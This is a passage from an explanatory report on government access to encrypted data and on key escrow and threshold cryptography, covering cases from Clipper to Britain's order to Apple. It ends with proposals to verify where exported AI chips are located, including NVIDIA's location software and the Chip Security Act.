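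The department's notice to Congress did not name a culprit or list what the intruders had taken. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) describes the breach as linked to China. The case shows that split custody, even with two careful custodians, can protect data only until they release it. An investigator then keeps the results on an ordinary government network. The Clipper procedures kept the keys in double-locked safes but did little to protect the recordings of decrypted calls.

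### Britain's order to Apple

Britain tried to get access through Apple, which already held most of its customers' keys. Apple encrypts data stored in iCloud, its online storage service, but by default it keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can help customers who forget their passwords and give readable data to police who have legal authority. An optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, leaves the keys for most of this data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to. Apple still holds the keys for iCloud mail, contacts and calendars.

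The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that requires a company to be able to assist with surveillance. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received one. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank, says in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* (2025) that the order concerned Advanced Data Protection and covered Apple's users worldwide. Computer Weekly later described a court document suggesting that the order covered all data stored in iCloud. The document relied on "assumed facts", which a court adopts for the sake of argument without deciding whether they are true.

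That same month, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, the setting that lets customers keep their own keys. It said existing users there would eventually have to turn the setting off, but it did not announce a new way into the data. The setting remained available elsewhere, and Apple's ordinary storage kept working as before.

The American government objected. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about China. Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice and issued a second, which reporters believed applied only to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal claim, but a related case by campaign groups continued. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* gives the sequence of events. Liberty (2026), one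 of the groups, says the tribunal notified them in August 2026 of a second complaint from Apple.

For almost two years the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for certain national security cases, rejected that position on 19 November 2026. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirm that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. They describe a hearing in three parts. The first was public, the second excluded the campaign groups, and the third excluded Apple as well.

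They did so partly because officials had apparently been briefing newspapers about it. The tribunal inferred that the government had authorised those briefings, so official confirmation would tell hostile states little new, as *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) explains. But the judges accepted that publishing the notice's full contents and all the evidence would harm national security, so outsiders still could not examine exactly what the government had asked Apple to build or keep, which was one of the questions from 2015.

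A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped police and intelligence agencies for several years, and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This reasonably describes Apple's default storage, for which Apple has always held keys. It is less accurate for customers who had turned on Advanced Data Protection, because Apple could not read most of their data and would have to regain that ability.

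The dispute supports the 2015 report's warning about jurisdiction, because a British demand that reportedly covered users everywhere caused trouble even between close allies. It also shows that a government can sometimes get much of what it wants within its own borders. Britain got Advanced Data Protection withdrawn there without a worldwide agreement or a new custodian. The withdrawal left British users with weaker protection, and nobody has published evidence about how many investigations it has helped.

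### European law and the case still to come

The European Union has spent years looking for a compromise without choosing a mechanism. In December 2020 its governments adopted a resolution calling for "security through encryption and security despite encryption". In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for police access to data. The Commission promised to publish a technology roadmap on encryption in 2026, which would identify and assess possible solutions, and to provide Europol, the EU's police agency, with better decryption tools from 2030. In November 2025 EU governments dropped compulsory scanning of private messages from their version of a separate law against child sexual abuse material.

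The 2025 plan leaves open the possibility of access by design, but paying for better decryption tools is a different policy, because police can break into one suspect's phone without a copy of everybody's key. However, they may want to keep secret a flaw that the manufacturer could otherwise repair, and criminals may find the same flaw.

In February 2024, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Podchasov v Russia* that a legal duty to help decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate. Russia had demanded this help from the messaging service Telegram, which said it could not provide it for a few suspects without weakening encryption for all its users. The court is separate from the EU, and its judgments bind Britain.

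Apple makes a related argument in its British case, that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires. It also questions whether the 2016 Act lets the government regulate which security features a company offers. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful. The government can point out that Apple's default storage still encrypts British users' data and that police need legal authority to obtain it. Apple can answer that everyone in Britain has lost the option of keeping their own keys, although the police are interested in very few of those people.

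## 1992 to 2026: better ways to split custody and limit access

With Clipper, losing either half of a key meant losing the key. Cryptographers already knew how to avoid this. In 1979, fourteen years before the government announced the chip, Adi Shamir and George Blakley separately published methods for threshold sharing, which splits a secret among $n$ custodians so that any $t$ of them can rebuild it but fewer than $t$ learn nothing about it. Researchers later found ways to check the pieces, to use a key without putting it back together, and to make secret use of it expensive or detectable.

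### Any two of three custodians

Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. Whoever splits the key draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3. Each custodian gets the height of the line at one place. The arithmetic works like a clock with 11 hours, so 13 counts as 2:

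$$f(x) = 7 + 3x \pmod{11}, \qquad f(1) = 10,\quad f(2) = 2,\quad f(3) = 5.$$

Custodians 1 and 2 can recover the key by comparing their numbers. The line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is 3 on this clock. The key is one step back from 10, so it is $10 - 3 = 7$. Custodian 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 10. For each of the 11 possible keys, exactly one slope would take the line through that point. The slope was random, so the share doesn't rule out any key. Real systems use a clock with an enormous number of hours. To require three custodians, they use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

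Custodians can also replace their shares without changing the key. They add a second random line that crosses the axis at zero to the original line, which changes every share but leaves the crossing point at 7. If they do this between January and June, a thief who copies custodian 1's share in January and custodian 2's in June has points from two different lines and can't use them to find the key. This protection depends on the custodians deleting their old shares, including backups.

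Threshold sharing alone doesn't fix two of Clipper's weak points, because whoever splits the key and whoever reassembles it each see the whole key.

### Shares that custodians can check

A custodian's share may also be worthless. *Failsafe Key Escrow* (Kilian and Leighton, 1994) points out that custodians using the 1979 methods might discover only after a court order that a criminal had given them useless shares. Clipper avoided this by having officials generate the keys in a secure room, but that required special chips.

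*Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (Micali, 1993) proposed letting people choose their own keys. Each user would split a private key into five pieces and send one to each of five trustees, who might include judges, Congress or a civil-rights group. Each trustee could check its piece without seeing the others or the key. A central office would publish the user's public key only after all five trustees had approved.

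The check uses a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse, which is raising a number to a secret power on a very large clock. One version, by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, fits the line above. The user publishes $A = g^{7}$, made from the key, and $B = g^{3}$, made from the slope. Custodian $i$, who holds the share $y_i = 7 + 3i$, checks that

$$g^{y_i} = A \cdot B^{\,i}.$$

With $g = 2$ on a clock of 23 hours, $A$ is 13 and $B$ is 8. Custodian 1 has the share 10 and computes $2^{10} = 1024$, which is 12 on this clock. Multiplying the published numbers gives $13 \times 8 = 104$, which is also 12, so the share is good. If the user had sent 9 instead, the custodian would have got 6 and rejected the share. The number $A$ is also the user's public key, so the check proves that the share belongs to the key other people will use to encrypt messages, which Clipper's 16-bit checksum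 did not prove.

A valid share does not prove that its owner will use the matching key. Kilian and Leighton showed that criminals could exploit Micali's system to exchange messages that the government could not read, even if it had every escrowed key. They proposed having the user and the authorities choose each key together, and accepted that people could still communicate by other means. Micali answered the same worry by arguing that criminals would struggle to find convenient alternatives if all mass-market products were escrowed. His argument depends on nearly everyone adopting the system, which Clipper never achieved.

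### Using a key without rebuilding it

With Clipper, police received a chip's whole unit key. In threshold decryption, each custodian does part of the decryption and keeps its share.

Suppose someone encrypts a session key $K$ under the public key $A = g^{s}$, where $s$ is the private key that the custodians share. The sender picks a random number $k$ and sends $R = g^{k}$ along with $K \cdot A^{k}$. To recover $K$, police must divide by $A^{k}$, which equals $R^{s}$. On a straight line, the height at zero is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2, so $s = 2y_1 - y_2$. Custodian 1 therefore sends the police $R^{y_1}$, custodian 2 sends $R^{y_2}$, and the police compute

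$$R^{s} = \frac{(R^{y_1})^{2}}{R^{y_2}}.$$

This gives them one session key. They cannot work out $y_1$, $y_2$ or $s$ from what they received, and the next message has a different $R$, so they have to ask the custodians again. When the court order expires, the custodians stop answering. Custodians can also generate the key jointly at the start, so that no single machine ever holds the whole key.

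This partly answers the objection in *Keys Under Doormats* that police demands for speed would make split keys impractical. Computers can exchange these numbers in seconds, but only if every custodian's computer is connected and replies automatically. If the custodians also all run the same software, one flaw could expose all their shares. Having staff at each custodian read the request first would be safer but slower.

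If enough custodians were dishonest, they could still decrypt messages in secret. In 2021 Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer noted in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* that misuse of a stolen decryption key may leave no trace, whereas misuse of a stolen signing key tends to produce forged certificates or software that others can find. They said technical experts were divided on whether threshold cryptography, secure hardware and policy safeguards would be enough.

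### Answering a question without opening the records

Investigators sometimes need only the answer to a question about a large set of records. In 2010 the FBI was looking for a gang that had robbed banks in Arizona and Colorado. A witness had seen one of the robbers using a mobile phone, so agents obtained three lists of phones that had connected to cell towers near the robberies and looked for numbers that appeared on all three. The search led to a suspect, but it gave the FBI records on 149,999 people, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro 2026), a survey of access proposals and their critics.

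Researchers later designed a method that would have given the FBI only the numbers that appeared on all three lists. The phone company would have kept everything else encrypted, and would not have learned which places and times the FBI had asked about. This is an example of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from their private data and learn nothing beyond what the result implies.

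Addition is the easiest case. Suppose one judge has issued 4 surveillance orders and another has issued 7, and they want to publish the total but not their own figures. Each splits the figure into two numbers that add up to it and sends one to each of two servers:

| | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 31 | −27 | 4 |
| Judge B | −12 | 19 | 7 |
| Sum | 19 | −8 | 11 |

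Each server adds what it received and publishes the sum, and 19 − 8 = 11. Neither server sees a judge's figure. (Real systems do this on a clock as well, so that each number is completely random.)

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed such a system for the roughly 900 American federal judges. Having hundreds of judges compute together was far too slow, so each judge would divide their figures among servers at the 12 regional appeals courts. A judge's figures would stay secret unless someone compromised all 12 servers. The servers could also exchange more messages to compute more complex statistics, such as how many judges had ordered data from Google more than ten times.

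Somebody still has to decide which questions to allow. Two totals that are harmless on their own can together reveal one judge's figure if one total covers every judge and the other leaves out only that judge. Joint computation also cannot correct false data. If a judge reports 4 orders instead of 40, the total will be wrong, and nobody can detect the error from the calculation.

### How much an extra custodian helps

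Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised during some period and a 5% chance of being unavailable when a lawful request arrives. Suppose also that the custodians fail independently of one another.

If a key needs two custodians out of two, a thief has to compromise both, and the chance is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. But a lawful request fails if either is missing, which has a chance of $1 - 0.95^2$, or 9.75%. With two out of three, the chance that at least two are compromised is

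$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.73%. The chance that at least two are unavailable is the same. The third custodian makes theft about three times as likely as with two of two, and makes a failed request about 13 times less likely.

Now add a 2% chance of a single event that compromises every custodian at once, such as a political order that all of them obey. For two of two, the chance of compromise becomes

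$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0025 = 0.02245,$$

or about 2.2%, nine times the original figure.

| Custodians needed | Compromised, if independent | Unavailable, if independent | Compromised, with the 2% shared event |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.2% |
| Two of three | 0.73% | 0.73% | 2.7% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| Five of five | 0.00003% | 22.6% | 2.0% |

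Micali's system needed all five trustees to recover a key, and he called the chance of someone corrupting five federal judges "absolutely remote". He is right if the judges are independent, since the chance is then about one in 3.2 million. With the shared event it is one in 50, hardly better than with two custodians. Micali accepted that all the trustees might routinely conspire under a totalitarian government.

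These percentages are invented, but they show that reducing the shared risk helps more than improving each custodian's security. Better security that halved each custodian's individual risk, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the two-of-two figure only from 2.2% to 2.1%. Halving the chance of the shared event would lower it to 1.2%. If the two custodians were in different countries, and each faced its own separate 2% chance of such an order, the figure would fall to about 0.5%. However, more requests would be refused, because either country could block a request that the other thought lawful.

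Clipper's two agents both belonged to the executive branch, and both had to release their halves of the key on the same certification from the police. Varia (2018), in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, recommends requiring approval from several institutions, and mentions splitting keys between governments as one option. He also warns that technology companies have had trouble telling whether a request comes from an authorised officer. A forged request good enough to fool one custodian may fool the others too, even if they belong to different institutions.

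*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a Chinese identity system for AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf. The state could use the system to find out who is behind an agent. The paper proposes state escrow but concedes that threshold custody resists abuse better. It advises "do not deploy escrow here" where nobody can show that courts constrain the escrow authority.

### Making each access expensive

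Splitting a key does not limit how often the custodians use it. Charles Wright and Mayank Varia suggested doing without custodians and making every decryption cost money. They called the idea "crypto crumple zones", after the parts of a car designed to give way in a crash.

An ordinary key is one of at least $2^{128}$ possibilities, far too many for anyone to try. A crumpled key is one of perhaps $2^{60}$. In CyberWire's *Crypto crumple zones* (2018), an interview, Wright estimates that trying all of these would use about $1,000 of electricity, based on the best Bitcoin-mining hardware then on sale. With $2^{70}$ possibilities, the cost would be about $1 million. A criminal would still pay $1,000 to read a message worth $10,000, so Wright and Varia added a much harder puzzle that anyone would have to solve once before attempting any message. They put its cost between $150 million and $2 billion.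 If $I$ is the cost of entry and $M$ the cost per message, reading $n$ messages costs

$$C = I + Mn.$$

The police can afford to read a few messages but not everybody's. No custodian holds a key that someone could steal, and users' devices never have to contact the government.

Wright and Varia (2018), in *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata*, applied this to stored business records, such as a phone company's list of who called whom. The company would encrypt each record under its own crumpled key. It would also keep a similarly encrypted index of which records mention each phone number, so that police could pay to find one suspect's calls without opening everyone's. They assumed each record would cost $8 to open and each person makes 100 calls a month. Following one suspect for a year would then cost $100 \times 12 \times 8 = \$9{,}600$, and following all 300 million Americans would cost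 $2.88 trillion.

These prices would fall as computers improved. If computing costs halved every 18 months, a ten-year-old record would cost about 8 cents to open, and a year of everyone's calls about $28 billion. In the interview, Varia proposes to keep making the puzzles harder and to set them with future prices in mind. Harder puzzles protect new records, but anyone who had already copied the old ones could wait until they were cheap enough to open.

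The price is also the same whether a search is lawful or not. Wright says a dictator could spend whatever he liked on tracking down his critics. Green and colleagues object that police are unlikely to accept prohibitive costs in legitimate cases, and that the puzzles do little to reveal misuse. The last point seems the most serious, because an agency with a large budget could read a journalist's messages without anyone finding out.

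### Making each access public

Courts often seal surveillance orders so that suspects do not learn of them, and some judges forget to unseal them. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest. Frankle and colleagues wanted the public to be able to detect such abuses without learning who was under surveillance.

In their system, a judge who signs an order posts a cryptographic commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit. The commitment hides the order but prevents the judge from changing it later. The judge also posts the date the order's seal expires, so anyone can ask for the order then. When an agency sends the order to a company, it posts a commitment to its request and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches an order on the ledger without revealing either. The company does the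 same for the data it hands over.

The Brooklyn prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, because no judge had posted a matching order. But Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company acting together could post nothing. Their ledger records access but does not control it, so in that case they rely on a judge to ask for the missing entries if the data is used as evidence in court.

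Green and colleagues tried to close that gap by making publication a condition of decryption. Before they could decrypt anything, police would have to get a judge's approval, then publish some information about the warrant and a proof that it complied with fixed public rules, such as a limit on the number of targets. A corrupt judge and a corrupt officer could still approve an improper warrant, but they would have to leave an entry in a public ledger. The ledger holds no secret keys, so a thief would gain nothing by breaking into it.

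In the scheme for future messages, each sender's device would fetch the latest entry from the ledger and attach a second encrypted copy of every message. Police could open that copy only if a published warrant already covered the message, and otherwise it would reveal nothing.

Limiting access to past messages is much harder. A sender in March does not know whom the police will be investigating in June, so every message sent in March must be possible to open later. An ordinary escrow key would allow this, but whoever held it could also open every message in secret. Green and colleagues considered witness encryption, which locks a message so that anyone with proof of a stated fact can open it. Here the fact would be that a judge has approved a warrant and the police have published it. They needed a strong form of witness encryption that probably does not exist for statements in general, and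 they proved that any system with their guarantees for past messages would amount to a special case of that strong form. They concluded that such access was cryptographically implausible and might be inherently open to abuse. A newer paper, *Deflating Mass-Surveillance Attempts in the Post-Snowden Era*, by Bruschi, Esposito and colleagues, also combines witness encryption with a blockchain to allow access only under preset conditions, so its design needs a practical version of witness encryption as well.

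In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) suggested a simpler rule for messaging services. Each use of the access system would require a public log entry that covered a single device. If police accessed 200 devices one month and 200,000 the next, the public would notice. The service could add fake entries to hide the exact number of devices accessed, and a board with legal powers would investigate signs of abuse. The log would not stop the first few improper uses, but it would make mass surveillance very hard to hide.

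### One phone at a time

Access is easier to limit for seized phones than for messages in transit, because the police must physically have the phone. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed CLEAR, in which each phone would store its own unlocking code, encrypted so that only the manufacturer could read it. Police with a warrant would get the encrypted code from the phone's display, send it to the manufacturer, and receive the decrypted code in return.

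When the cryptographer Eran Tromer saw the scheme presented, he found a way to attack it. Suppose a criminal has stolen Alice's phone and cannot open it. The criminal builds a fake phone that displays the encrypted code from Alice's, and arranges for the police to seize the fake. The police get a warrant, obtain Alice's unlocking code from the manufacturer, and type it into the fake phone, which transmits it to the criminal. The attack works even though every official acts lawfully, because nothing ties the displayed code to the phone the police are holding. Monteiro recounts that later researchers outlined possible repairs but did not build them into a full protocol.

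Critics also worried about the manufacturer's master key. Ozzie's supporters compared it to the key that a manufacturer already protects for signing software updates. Matthew Green, one of the designers of the public-warrant system, answered that a manufacturer would use the master key far more often than the update key, which it needs perhaps once a month. Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who studies encryption policy, noted that more people would also need access to the master key if the manufacturer had to handle many requests a day. Varia suggested processing requests in batches, on the same schedule as updates. This would bring the risk to the master key closer to the risk to the update key, but a detective with an urgent case might have to wait weeks.

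Stefan Savage, a computer scientist, proposed a stricter version. Police would have to keep the phone for a set period before it would open, and it would show its owner a notice that someone had tried to unlock it. Both features make secret searches harder. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) goes further. A group of custodians must approve the unlocking, and police must then physically find several randomly chosen people and use their devices to complete it. The process is deliberately laborious, and its designers did not expect police to prefer it to ordinary key escrow. The scheme would fail if police secretly coerced all the custodians, or routinely silenced the people chosen.

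### What researchers think is ready

Varia wrote in 2018 that no existing proposal was strong enough to use, though several might work in combination. In 2026, Monteiro reports that researchers with very different views of exceptional access still agree that no proposal is ready for the billions of people who own smartphones. In *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, a set of lecture slides from June 2026, Preneel also writes that "[n]o solutions are known that offer reasonable tradeoffs."

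These judgments concern phones and private messages, where a design must work for billions of users and for police in many countries. The tools for splitting custody are more mature than the complete access systems. Threshold sharing is decades old and its secrecy is proven, and Frankle and colleagues showed that their computations were fast enough for the whole federal judiciary. A scheme with a few custodians and a limited set of records could use both techniques without waiting for witness encryption.

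Monteiro's own objection would remain even if the engineering succeeded. A secure access system still has to be built into everyone's device, including the devices of people under no suspicion, and he argues that a right to privacy should bear on that. He does not say what such a right would contain, but his argument explains why better cryptography might satisfy critics who fear stolen keys without reducing other critics' opposition.

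## 2024 to 2026: proposals to track AI chips and record where they are

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from the ten or more smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is a chance to divert it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which ran the key recovery rules of the 1990s under its old name, the Bureau of Export Administration, is responsible for catching smugglers. It works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies'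 own disclosures and visits to customers abroad. Since 2024, researchers and members of Congress have been looking for ways to make the chips themselves easier to find.

### Timing a chip's reply

A location check needs a trusted server in a known place and a chip with its own private key. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server then stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's public key. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and only someone with the chip's private key can produce it.

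The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance the signal could have covered. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal moves at speed $v$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

At the speed of light in optical fibre, a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within about 1,000 km. In a vacuum, light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and the limit rises to

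$$ \frac{300 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}500\text{ km}.$$

The fibre limit is realistic for ordinary internet traffic, but only the vacuum limit is impossible to beat. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so a smuggler with a private radio link could meet the 10-millisecond limit from more than 1,000 km away.

The assumed signal speed affects which locations a reply can rule out. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply in 15 milliseconds. If the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 1,500 km, which rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 2,250 km, so the chip could be on Hainan. To rule out Hainan regardless of the link a smuggler uses, the server would need a reply within about 13 milliseconds.

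The time the chip takes to sign, delays at routers and indirect cable routes all make the chip look further away than it is. An owner can slow a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves very little. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

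*NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, or 32 km. Light in fibre travels 32 km and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the server has to be close to the chip. An accuracy of 32 km is easily enough to tell Singapore from China, but it may not be enough to tell Singapore from Malaysia, because Johor Bahru is less than 30 km from central Singapore.

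A successful check shows that something with the chip's key was inside the circle at that moment. If someone had copied the key out of the chip, the chip itself could be elsewhere. The check does not show who owns the chip, what it is computing or who is using it. A chip in Kuala Lumpur passes whether its user is a local hospital or a company in Beijing that rents it over the internet.

A failed check is harder to interpret, because a chip unplugged for repair and a smuggled chip in a data centre with no outside connection both fail to reply. If a regulator checked 100,000 chips every day and one in a thousand failed to reply for innocent reasons, it would have 100 false alarms a day to sort out. Sorting them out would require knowing whom to call about each chip, so the timing data is of little use without a record of who has the chips.

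### Comparing timing with inspection

In a study published in October 2026, CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared geolocation with four other categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory management tools. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed replies. Feldgoise explained the results in his interview with Tavenner.

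Of the methods assessed, only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

To compare the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. Running so many scenarios is a good way to test whether the ranking depends on particular numbers, such as an inspector's travel costs, but the ranking could still be wrong if all the scenarios share a false assumption.

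The result is still plausible. Suppose BIS could afford to visit 50 of 1,000 data centres a year, chosen at random. A data centre that had sold its chips to a smuggler would have a 5% chance of being visited in any one year and about 14% over three years. Once the software is running, a timed check can cover every data centre every day for little extra money.

Feldgoise warned that timed replies still have serious limitations, and suggested using inspections to follow up on suspicious results. He expected location checks to give investigators leads and to force smugglers to spend money on getting around them. He thought this expense would deter some smuggling, but said it was impossible to know exactly how much it would deter.

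### NVIDIA's software, from optional to required

NVIDIA built software that estimates which country a chip is in and demonstrated it privately. It later told Wccftech that it was beginning to offer the software to customers, who could choose whether to install it. The location feature is part of Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent reports to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer logs in to a portal. NVIDIA says the portal shows the chips in a global view or by "compute zone", a group of servers that the customer enrolled from the same place. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be.

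According to Converge Digest, NVIDIA released the agent's source code so that operators can audit what it collects. Clipper's buyers could not do this. Customers can use the code to see what data leaves their servers, but not how long NVIDIA keeps it or who else reads it.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software, until then optional, at "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. NVIDIA gave no date for the requirement to begin, according to Voltgrid News. The trade journalist Dylan Martin, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), reports that by NVIDIA's count the service already monitored more than 100,000 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. NVIDIA also plans to keep visiting customers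 after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

One of NVIDIA's resellers, International Computer Concepts, seemed willing to go along. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that if promising to install the software helped customers in Malaysia get approval for their chips, "by all means, we're going to do it". American software companies had a similar incentive to adopt key recovery in 1996, but their foreign competitors could leave it out. Someone who wants the newest NVIDIA chips, however, has to get them from NVIDIA.

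NVIDIA may also be collecting information more sensitive than location. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must name their customers and state how much capacity each needs before NVIDIA allocates chips. NVIDIA declined to comment and has not published such a requirement.

New export rules would explain why it might want the names. Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres that supply more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China have needed an American licence. Location checks cannot enforce that rule, because the chips may be exactly where they should be, so enforcement requires knowing who is renting them.

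A database built to catch counterfeit or altered chips could also become a rough record of where they are. NVIDIA has a service that confirms a chip is genuine, and the terms for a research version state that the company collects the customer's IP address along with certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. An IP address usually reveals the country and often the city.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

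The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for AI chips that leave the United States or move between or within other countries. Its supporters introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Michigan congressman Huizenga offered a later text, dated 28 June, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

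Under the amendment, the Commerce Department would first study the options and recommend a set of "chip security mechanisms" to Congress. Within a year of the act becoming law, it would have to require one on every covered chip that goes abroad. The definition covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. Commerce could choose among:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
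- periodic statements, called attestations, by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks using timed replies to a trusted server;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips.

The requirements could differ by region and company. A large American cloud provider with data centres in Europe might only have to attest that its chips are still there, while a small company in Southeast Asia might have to accept daily location checks. Attestation is not one of the two methods CSET judged adequate, but the amendment would allow it only where the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

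A separate enforcement part of the amendment goes further than checking for smuggling. Commerce "may" keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip. It may also require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips that go abroad to supply the information for that record. Commerce would not have to create the record, but it could do so without returning to Congress.

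The amendment's limits are weaker than they first appear. Nothing in it may be "construed to direct" Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area), or anything else that might hinder the chip. Nor may it be construed to direct Commerce to require hardware changes or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. These clauses mean that Congress is not ordering Commerce to do any of this, but they don't prohibit Commerce from doing it, and the same list preserves Commerce's other existing enforcement powers.

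The amendment leaves most decisions about data security to Commerce. When Commerce proposes its regulations, it must ask the public how organisations should "securely" share information. It must also explain how the rules would work in countries whose privacy laws restrict such data or whose data localisation laws require it to stay in the country. If Commerce later adds stronger mechanisms, it must prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. The confidentiality provisions of existing export-control law, which generally keep such information from the public, would also cover the record.

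The amendment does not require anyone to encrypt the record, divide it between custodians, delete old entries or get a court order before reading it. It neither mentions nor forbids escrow or split custody, so Commerce could write such safeguards into its regulations.

The amendment also asks Commerce whether the United States could relax export limits for some countries if their chips carried these mechanisms. The Clinton administration made encryption companies much the same offer, but access to chips that buyers badly want is probably a stronger incentive.

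If the president signed the act on 1 January 2027, Commerce's report would be due by 30 July, its proposed regulations by 28 September and the final rule by 1 January 2028. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that such deadlines are far too long for such a fast-changing technology. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, also points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. A data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can borrow chips to replace missing ones, or hide chips it should not have.

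The act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. In July, lawmakers had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the defence bill, a step Beijing denounced, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the three measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to enter the bill, as Faisal explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), but congressional leaders had not released the final text, which could still differ from Huizenga's version. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances looked good.

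### The argument over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This political objection could also become a legal one, because the June amendment would let Commerce require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. If location checks were infeasible on that day, a chip company could argue that Commerce had no power to demand them under the initial rule.

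Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had discussed the technical questions with him privately and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, according to Newsroom America.

Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations he described, so his account alone is weak evidence. NVIDIA's conduct is stronger evidence. Less than three weeks later, the company announced that it would require location-verification software at neoclouds abroad, and it was already running that software on more than 100,000 GPUs. That makes it difficult to argue that nobody can build such a system.

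The trade group may still be right about the harder problem of detecting deliberate evasion. The customers who had installed Fleet Intelligence by November 2026 did so voluntarily and, unlike smugglers, had little reason to deceive it. Their use of the software on servers with 100,000 chips shows that it works at that scale, but not how often it would catch someone trying to defeat it.

### Who would hold the data

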